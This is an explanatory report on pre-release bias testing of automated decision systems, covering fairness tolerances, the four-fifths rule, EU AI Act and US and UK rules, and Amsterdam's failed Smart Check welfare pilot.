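If the system meets every tolerance in the profile, it passes. If it doesn't, the provider can try to repair it. ISO/IEC lists many methods, such as collecting more data on a group, removing inputs that act as proxies, or training the model to reduce both its errors and the gap between groups.

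Each repaired version needs a new test, preferably on new data, since developers who repeatedly test on the same files may end up with a system that is fair only on those files. Even with new data, repeated attempts weaken the gate. A system whose true gap is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing an equivalence test. If the provider makes ten changes that have no effect and tests after each one, the chance of passing at least once is

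1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40 percent. The provider should therefore report every attempt, and the gate should either limit their number or become stricter with each one.

A third option is to restrict the system's use. If it works well for applicants under 60 but there is too little data on older ones, the owner could release it for the younger group and have caseworkers handle the rest. This avoids an untested risk, but it isn't necessarily fairer to older people, because caseworkers make mistakes too. If neither repair nor restriction is enough, the owner has to reject the system.

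The European risk management draft makes management responsible for the policy for setting acceptance criteria. Under ISO/IEC, "the organization" decides whether a difference is acceptable, but it must declare which stakeholders took part, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied. These requirements do not imply that a dissatisfied stakeholder can stop the release.

The person who approves a release should not be responsible for meeting the project's deadline, and only someone more senior than the approver should be able to override a failed test. An override can be reasonable, for instance if the existing process is causing serious harm and the new system narrowly misses one tolerance. The record should then state that the system failed, who accepted the risk and why, and when the override expires. If the owner raises the tolerance instead, later readers will think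 the system passed.

The approval also has to lapse when the system changes. The ISO/IEC specification requires the test report to include criteria for repeating the tests. Changes to consider include retraining, a new data source, a redesigned screen, new kinds of users and a new purpose. A changed threshold should also count, as the example above shows. The specification also mentions changing social norms, since people may come to object to a difference they once accepted, even if the software stays the same.

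### Four yardsticks for the same system

So far the tolerance has limited the gap between groups, but an owner can also compare a system with a fixed minimum, its previous version or the people it replaces. Suppose the city is considering a new system, and that the new system, the old one and caseworkers working alone all catch the same share of real mistakes. They differ in how many correct applicants they wrongly select:

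| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| Previous version | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
| Caseworkers alone | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

The new system fails if the rule is that the gap may not exceed 2 points. It passes if the rule is that no group's false positive rate may exceed 10 percent. It also passes if the rule is that no group may be worse off than under the previous version, even though the gap has tripled. Compared with the caseworkers, the new system has a much smaller gap and makes fewer mistakes overall, but members of group A are slightly worse off.

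Parity between groups is the standard closest to the idea of discrimination. Its main weakness is that an owner can meet it by treating the better-off group worse. If the city raised group A's rate from 6 to 7.5 percent, the gap would shrink to 1.5 points and the system would pass. Another 15 of every 1,000 correct applicants in group A would face a needless investigation, and nobody in group B would benefit.

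A minimum performance for every group avoids this, because making one group worse off never helps a system pass. It also protects people from a system that is equally bad for everyone. But it permits large inequalities within the limit. If a system may wrongly flag at most 10 percent of any group, one that wrongly flags 1 percent of one group and 10 percent of another would pass.

Comparing an update with the previous version is useful because the city will keep using the old system if it rejects the new one. But if the old system is very unfair, the new one can improve on it and still be unfair. Small losses can also add up. If each version may be one point worse than the last, five updates can make a group five points worse off without failing any test. The owner can prevent this by always comparing with the first approved version.

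Comparing a system with the existing human process matters most when an organisation first considers automating a decision. A system with a gap of 3 points falls short of the ideal but looks good if the caseworkers' gap is 10. However, the caseworkers' error rates are often unknown, because nobody has checked the files they chose not to investigate. For a fair comparison, the system and the caseworkers must assess the same files, and someone must check the results without knowing which of them selected each file. The comparison should also include improving the human process, which may be cheaper than buying software.

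These standards measure different things, so a release gate can reasonably use more than one. The city could set a maximum error rate for every group, limit the gap between groups, and require an explanation if any group does worse than before. The new system in the table would then fail because of its gap. The sensible response would be to repair it, because keeping the previous version would mean more needless investigations in both groups.

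### Why is the four-fifths rule a weak tolerance?

Many organisations want a ready-made threshold, and the best known is the four-fifths rule from US employment testing. The 80 percent figure has no scientific basis. It was a compromise between members of a committee advising California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s, some of whom favoured 70 percent and others 90. The federal agencies that adopted the rule in 1978 explained the following year that it was a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. Under their guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one can be disregarded if it is based on very few people.

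The rule is flawed as a general tolerance because the same ratio can represent very different numbers of people. An employer that selects 90 percent of one group and 73 percent of another has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, despite a gap of 17 percentage points. If it selects 2 percent and 1.5 percent, the ratio is 0.75 and it fails, although the gap is only half a point. The second gap may still matter to applicants competing for a few good jobs, but it is hard to see why a benefits office or a hospital should treat it as more serious than the first.

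A process with several stages can also fail a fairness threshold that each stage passes. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and a company screens CVs, then sets a test, then holds interviews. If one group's selection rate is 85 percent of the other's at each stage, every stage passes, but the ratio over the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. A software vendor that tests only its own stage would miss the overall gap.

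The rule also compares only selection rates, so a system can pass while selecting the wrong people from a disadvantaged group. It is still useful for its original purpose of helping agencies with limited staff decide which employers to look at first. A release check has a different purpose, and the gap it allows should depend on the harm that particular system can cause.

### Was a fairer model available?

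A tolerance determines whether a gap is acceptable, but the owner may be able to easily avoid even an acceptable gap. Under long-standing US law on indirect discrimination, even if a company can justify a rule with unequal effects, the person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

Machine learning makes such alternatives easier to find. Developers make many choices that barely affect a model's accuracy, such as which inputs to include, how to treat missing values and how complex the model may be. Models that perform about equally well overall can make mistakes about different people, so the gaps between groups can differ too. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

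Suppose a lender trains three models to predict who will repay:

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current choice | 0.760 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.759 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.745 | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

Alternative 1 is almost as accurate as the current choice, and the difference of 0.001 could easily be due to chance, so the lender would have little reason to refuse it. Alternative 2 is harder to judge. It approves 1,000 more of every 10,000 Black applicants than the current choice, but it is less accurate and might lead to 50 more defaults for every 10,000 loans. Defaults cost the lender money and can damage the borrower's credit record. Whether alternative 2 "serves the same purpose" depends on how much accuracy a lender can be expected to give up.

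A release gate can require the provider to search for alternatives and record why the provider rejected them. ISO/IEC already lists a technique for this kind of search, in which developers train a large family of models and weigh performance against bias when choosing between them.

If a developer searches 100 equally unfair models for the fairest one, and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best-looking model will appear about 5 points fairer than it really is. Models tested on the same applicants tend to have similar measurement errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer should still test the chosen model on new data. Another thousand models might always include a fairer one, so a duty to make a reasonable search is easier to defend than a duty to find the fairest model possible.

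The best-known public dispute over such a search concerned Upstart, a US company whose machine-learning models assess personal loan applicants for banks. The models used applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan of $30,000 than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor the company's lending model.

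The monitor found a disparity in approval rates between Black and white applicants large enough to justify a search for alternatives. The parties agreed that the search was worthwhile, but the final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse between the monitor and Upstart over how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up to reduce the disparity.

The disagreement is understandable. A small loss of accuracy across many loans costs a lender real money, but a civil rights lawyer will point out that a rule against any loss would rule out almost every alternative. One partial solution is to treat a loss as negligible if it is no larger than the normal variation between test samples, but with a very large sample this allows almost no loss. It would have been better to agree on an acceptable loss before the search began, for the same reason that a provider should set its tolerances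 before the test.

### Who should fix the tolerances?

The European drafts largely let providers set the numerical limits. The risk management draft by CEN and CENELEC requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A specification from Danish Standards goes further and lets the reader decide which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral. The best argument for this approach is that acceptable gaps depend on the use. A limit that suits a cancer detection tool may make no sense for one that ranks job applicants, and the provider usually knows most about what its system can achieve.

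But the provider also bears the cost of a strict limit and profits from a loose one. The scope of prEN 18283 makes this more troubling. According to DIN, the bias it covers includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer under their specification of the system. The same passage refers to the AI Act, which should prevent a company from simply declaring discrimination to be wanted, but companies can still take a view of their system's purpose that suits them. When France's equalities regulator examined job advertisements on Facebook in 2025, those for preschool teachers were going to women 93 percent of the time and those for mechanics 6 percent. Meta argued that its algorithm was reaching the people most interested, as a sports brand does by advertising in a sports magazine, but the regulator found the practice discriminatory.

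Standards bodies could set common limits, which would make results comparable and stop providers from competing to be lenient. Davis and Schmidt doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to do so, because their expertise is mainly technical and how much inequality to accept is a political question. If the bodies try to settle it by consensus, the participants may never agree, or they may produce a standard that is too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers.

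Participation in the standards committees is also disputed. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the committees on AI as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. In September 2025 the EU's ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a civil society organisation complained that the standards bodies need not disclose information about those involved (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). By November 2026 she had asked the European Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

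Time pressure has made this problem worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS notes that the accelerated drafts cover datasets and bias, and that critics, including some of the drafters, think the smaller group weakens the principle of consensus. The standards bodies call the measures exceptional and have kept the public comment stage.

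Regulators or parliaments have a better claim than providers to decide how much inequality the law should tolerate, and they don't profit from a lenient limit. But it is hard for them to find numbers that fit many different systems. The history of the four-fifths rule suggests that a single official figure soon becomes a target, even when the people who set it insist that it is only a guide.

The people affected know best how a wrong decision harms them. A benefits claimant can explain what six weeks without money means in a way that a developer cannot. But claimants will not all agree, and a measure that helps one group may burden another, so someone must still decide after consulting them. At present, the people affected are poorly placed to object. Napolitano points out that the bias profile is shared only between the provider and the authorities, and that people have no right to know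 in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable.

Dividing the decision about how large a gap to tolerate seems better than giving it to one party. Regulators could set outer limits for the most serious harms, such as losing subsistence payments, and providers could set stricter limits for each system after consulting the people it will affect. Publishing the bias profile, with any trade secrets removed, would let outsiders challenge the limits before the system goes into use.

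## Which laws require a bias test before deployment?

None of the main laws in the EU, the United States or Britain bars a system from use because the gap between two groups' results exceeds a particular number. The EU's AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against limits set in advance, but the providers will choose the limits. US federal agencies already have to test the AI behind their most serious decisions. Most private companies in the United States don't have to, though they can still lose a lawsuit over a biased system. In Britain, a public body can break the law just by failing to find out whether its software is biased.

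### What the AI Act requires before release

The Act's main testing duty is in its rule on risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge any remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

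The article doesn't name the metrics or require any of them to compare groups. The provider of a hiring tool might therefore set only a threshold for overall accuracy. This would be hard to defend, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so discrimination is one of the risks the provider has to control. But the provider could still choose a lenient measure.

If a system misses the thresholds set under Article 9, the provider cannot properly declare that the system complies with the Act, and may not release it without that declaration. But Article 9 does not stop a provider from relaxing a threshold after a failed test and testing again, since the new threshold would also be "prior defined". An inspector who asked for the earlier results might object. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is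 higher.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as possible, free of errors. For systems that do not learn from data, such as a set of hand-written rules, only the test data have to meet these standards.

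Article 10 also covers assumptions about the data, in particular what they are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the maker of the US health tool that used medical costs as its label would have had to consider whether cost measures the need for care. A provider can discuss that assumption and still get it wrong, but an inspector would at least know to check it.

The rule on accuracy is weaker. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. It doesn't require separate figures for each group, though another article of the Act asks providers to include them "when appropriate". For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 also requires the provider to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later decisions. For example, a benefits system that sends investigators mainly to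 one neighbourhood will find most of its new cases there, and may then rate that neighbourhood as even riskier.

None of these articles defines a fair result. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer point out that the Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but does not require it of any system. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical meaning to come from technical standards, such as the draft prEN 18283, or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

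### Who checks the provider's work?

The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers assess their own systems before release, without an outside check, in seven of the eight areas on the Annex III list, including hiring, credit, benefits, education and the courts. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and checks its development process against that documentation. A city that built another system like Smart Check would carry out these steps itself.

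Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied officially recognised standards or, where available, specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, an independent organisation approved by the authorities (a notified body) must assess the provider's quality system and documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

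AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which often involves an outside body. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer that product law allows to skip the outside body may do so only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and there may not be enough qualified assessors for every hiring tool in Europe. But it lets the company that profits from a release decide whether its own evidence is good enough. Under Article 43, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

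An inspector who does look at a provider's evidence may find it hard to judge. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent gap between the Act's general requirements and the concrete checks that would demonstrate compliance. It proposes a list of such checks, divided into controls, which cover procedures and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Its seven checks on human oversight are all controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system. A provider could pass all seven without learning that caseworkers dismiss the system's wrong flags more often for one group than another.

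A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that describes the expected changes broadly enough could therefore go a long time without a new assessment, even if the gap between groups grows.

### What deployers have to assess

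The European Commission's *Article 27* separately requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to do this assessment.

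The Article 27 assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the supervisory authority of the results. Article 27 does not require a confusion matrix. The deployer must document any worrying findings, but they do not block deployment because the authority's approval is not needed.

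Deployers will submit their answers on a standard form. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and set a comment deadline of 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It is also looking for deployers to try the form on their own systems. The duty could be more useful if the final form included error rates by group, which a deployer could request from the provider or measure in a trial.

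### Why did the EU postpone these duties?

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products.

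The European Union justifies the delay by noting that technical standards, official guidance and many national authorities were not ready, and that complying without them would have cost companies much more. This concern is reasonable, because a provider that designed its tests in early 2026 might have had to redo them a year later if the official standard required a different procedure. Small companies would have found this hardest to afford.

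The case against the delay is that people will spend another 16 months applying for jobs and loans through systems that the Act does not require anyone to test. The late standards are also a weaker reason for delaying some duties than others. A provider may need a standard to know what its quality management system should contain, but it can compare false positive rates between women and men without one. The EU could have kept a duty to measure and record such gaps while postponing the rest.

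The delay also widens an existing exemption. Systems already on the market on the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that the exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model, as long as one copy was lawfully on the market before that date. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to new employers for years without running the test in Article 9. This gives companies a reason to release early and avoid redesigning their products, even when a redesign would make them fairer. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

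Some critics object to the delay because they think the Act itself is the problem. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postpones those demands. If that is right, companies will face the same burden in December 2027. The standards should at least be further along by then, though the delays so far give reason for doubt.

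### Permission to use sensitive data

The amendment also settled who may use sensitive data to look for bias. EU data protection law lets organisations process "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, only under narrow exceptions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict this creates between data protection and non-discrimination. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a comparison like Amsterdam's between Dutch and other applicants needs no special permission, unlike a comparison by ethnic origin.

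The original Act gave that permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union reasons that deployers can also cause bias, and that systems outside the high-risk category can do harm, for example by restricting access to permits and licences. Organisations can use the permission before December 2027.

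An organisation may process sensitive data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. It must restrict reuse of the sensitive data, control and document who has access, and use strong security measures such as replacing names with codes. It may not pass the data to anyone else. It must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

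Europe's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that the practice be used only when strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards.

Two of the conditions may make good tests harder. The ban on sharing prevents a provider that relies on this permission from giving its data to an outside auditor who wants to check the result. A trusted third party that already holds the data could still make the comparison, but it would need its own legal basis. The provider must also delete the data, so it may no longer have them when it needs to test the next version. It could keep the counts for each group, which would let an inspector check the arithmetic but not the labels.

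Article 4a does not require anyone to hand over their data, nor does it require deployers to look for bias. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for it. An employer that does not want to know whether its hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority can choose not to use the permission in Article 4a.

### Testing by US federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for those agencies' use of AI. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency might therefore argue that a score caseworkers merely consult is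 not a principal basis for their decisions.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, train the people who oversee it and offer those it affects a remedy or appeal. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* adds that the tests must simulate the outcomes expected in real use. This US requirement is stricter than the draft European standard, which only recommends testing outcomes. In healthcare, the memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects, for example, diagnosis, treatment or the allocation of care under public insurance.

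Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an agency must plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs poorly, and must stop using it if it cannot properly mitigate the risks. But the memo sets no limit on the gap between groups, and agencies can grant waivers, which they must track, report to OMB and disclose publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied.

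Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much of the current policy came from the Biden administration, including the pre-deployment tests and the waivers. However, the Biden-era memo explicitly directed agencies to assess how AI affected equity and to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. The current one calls more generally for safeguards against unlawful discrimination, so an agency could run the required test without comparing any groups.

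A later OMB memo, on buying AI, uses "bias" mainly in a political sense. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, AI that agencies buy must not have ideological judgments intentionally built in, and vendors must supply scores on benchmarks for accuracy and bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. A good score on such a benchmark would be little help in judging whether a benefits system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another.

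### The federal retreat from disparate impact

No general US federal law requires private companies to test a system for bias before using it. They have tested mainly because of the law on disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. If a company's software rejected far more Black than white applicants, the company might have to justify the gap in court or to a regulator, so it had good reason to test for that gap first.

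Much of the regulatory pressure to test for bias has disappeared since 23 April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the employment regulator told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact.

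The administration argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers and lenders to take race into account to avoid unequal results, which it regards as discrimination in itself. Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that few companies admit to discriminating, and that some discriminate without knowing it. For an AI system that doesn't use race as an input, testing its results may be the only practical way to detect discrimination.

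Federal agencies' retreat from disparate-impact enforcement does not bind private plaintiffs. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so rejected job applicants and tenants can still sue. The change may matter most in lending, where Black and colleagues found that companies test mainly because regulators supervise them. Banks may still keep their testing programmes for now, because courts can disagree with the new rule and a later administration can reverse it.

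New York City requires an annual bias audit of some hiring tools. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, do not require a test, but they allow a court to consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the result. An employer that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself.

### Colorado's retreat from a general duty

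In 2024, Colorado went further than any other state by passing a law on high-risk AI in areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run a risk management programme and complete an annual impact assessment. It did not set a maximum gap between groups, but a company that had never measured the gap would have struggled to show reasonable care.

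These duties never took effect. The legislature first postponed them from February to June 2026, after companies complained about the law's cost and vagueness. The federal government also objected, and a December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's law as one that might force AI models to produce false results. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

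Colorado's new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, so companies there have no general duty to test for bias, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply to them. Companies must tell people when automated technology plays a material part in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. An explanation can help an applicant discover that a lender used the wrong income figure, but it will not show that the lender's system rejects creditworthy applicants from one group twice as often as those from another.

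### Britain's equality duty and the Bridges case

Britain has a stricter law for public bodies, although it doesn't mention AI. Under the public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, a public authority must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever it exercises its functions. The duty applies before the authority adopts a policy and continues afterwards. It concerns how the authority reaches its decision, so a court can find a breach without finding that anyone suffered discrimination.

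The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to AI in August 2020, in a case brought by civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at public events to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Bridges argued that this kind of software can make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities, and that the force had not checked whether its own did.

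The force relied partly on a police officer's review of the people the software had matched, and that review found no sign of bias. The court pointed out that the review left out everyone the cameras had scanned without a match. Suppose the software wrongly matched 30 men and 20 women. If it had scanned 30,000 men and 20,000 women, the false positive rate would be 0.1 percent for both. If it had scanned 40,000 men and 10,000 women, the rate would be 0.075 percent for men and 0.2 percent for women. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth, because it deleted the data on unmatched faces almost immediately to protect people's privacy. The court accepted that the deletion was a proper safeguard, but thought it gave the force a reason to investigate the software in some other way.

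The manufacturer had declined to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their equality duty to a supplier. It did not find that the software was biased, but ruled that the force had breached the duty by never satisfying itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court also found fault with the legal framework for the cameras and with the force's data protection assessment.

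The judgment effectively requires a British public body to take reasonable steps to look for bias before using software of this kind, but it does not set a pass mark. An authority that measures a gap between groups, considers it seriously and uses the software anyway has probably met the equality duty, though it may still lose a claim for indirect discrimination if it cannot justify the gap. Because a supplier's refusal to share test results will not excuse the buyer, it is safer to agree access to them before signing a contract. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, a public research institute, test their facial recognition software on volunteers.

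## Does a result obtained before release hold in use?

A test on volunteers or old files shows how a system treats those people under those conditions. Once the system is in use, the applicants may be different, staff may react to its advice in unexpected ways, and a gap that the developers had closed may reopen. For example, Amsterdam's welfare screening program, Smart Check, looked fair after a repair but then failed on live applications.

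### Smart Check's first test

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace its caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications. More than half of the city's investigations of applications were finding nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

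The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out postal codes, sex, nationality and age. But staff had applied the training label subjectively. More than half of the files had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

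The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, persuaded the developers to drop some inputs, including age, but still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the project.

The city's chosen fairness target was for the model to wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. In the first test, the shares for non-Dutch and Dutch applicants differed by about 4 points. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants, with false positive rates of 43.88 and 25.86 percent. But 33.33 percent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 39.60 percent for Dutch applicants. The model was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly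 flag men than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly selected women and Dutch applicants more often.

### How did the city repair the model?

The developers tried to remove the gap by giving some training files more weight than others. Suppose the label "worth investigating" applies to 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality and 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality. The usual version of this method counts each labelled Western file as 1.25 files and each labelled non-Western file as 0.83. Unlabelled files get the opposite weights, 0.83 if Western and 1.25 if non-Western. After weighting, half of each group carries the label, so inputs that reveal nationality help less in predicting it.

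After the repair, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags, which was the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

The developers had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it stayed about the same. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong widened considerably, as expected given the conflict between fairness measures. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the repair widened that gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

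Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. He also objected more broadly to the city using people's past behaviour to judge them in this way, however well the model performed.

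### The live pilot of 2023

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags had real consequences. (The city's entry in the Algorithm Register gives the pilot's dates as April to July.) The city wrote work instructions and trained its staff so that they would not trust the model too much.

The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the share that found a problem was hardly higher than when caseworkers did the flagging.

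Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave up the whole project in autumn 2024. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

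### Why did the gap reverse?

Lighthouse Reports infers that the threshold was too low, because the model's ratio of false positives to false negatives was much higher in the pilot than before. This would explain the extra investigations fairly well, and it fits the way the city trained the model. If more than half of the people in the training files deserved an investigation, the model will probably give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

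The reversal is harder to explain, and the possible explanations here are conjecture. The low threshold may have contributed if many women and Dutch applicants scored just above it, but the published results do not show individual scores. The repair may have overcorrected, since the developers chose the weights to suit old files. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those two years earlier. Staff may also have judged the flags differently once an investigation affected someone's benefits. The model's errors in the pilot were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors, so part of the pattern may have come from the applicants or from how staff judged them.

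The result may also be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of the women and 9 percent of the men. Women would then be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two rates would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. If the rates were 22 and 18 percent, the interval would only just exclude zero. The city had good reason to doubt that the repair had worked, but the pilot is weaker evidence that the model had become biased against women.

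The reanalysis by Lighthouse Reports cannot settle the matter. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for each group. The city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test files. Its new results for the repaired model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding can explain, although they led to the same conclusions. The totals covered eight characteristics separately, such as sex or Dutch citizenship, so they cannot show results for groups defined by more than one characteristic or how the applicants had changed.

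Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human would review each application. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, no one can tell whether the caseworkers would have shown the same gaps that summer.

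### How can a fair system become unfair?

A difference between the people or conditions in the test data and those met in use is called distribution shift. It can open a gap even if the system treats identical files identically. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 5 percent of correct applications from employees, but 25 percent of those from self-employed people, whose finances are more complicated. A group's false positive rate is then

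FPR = share employed × 5% + share self-employed × 25%

If a quarter of the correct applicants in each group are self-employed, both groups have a rate of 10 percent, and the system passes. If self-employed people later make up half of the correct applicants in group B, that group's rate rises to 15 percent, even though the software has not changed.

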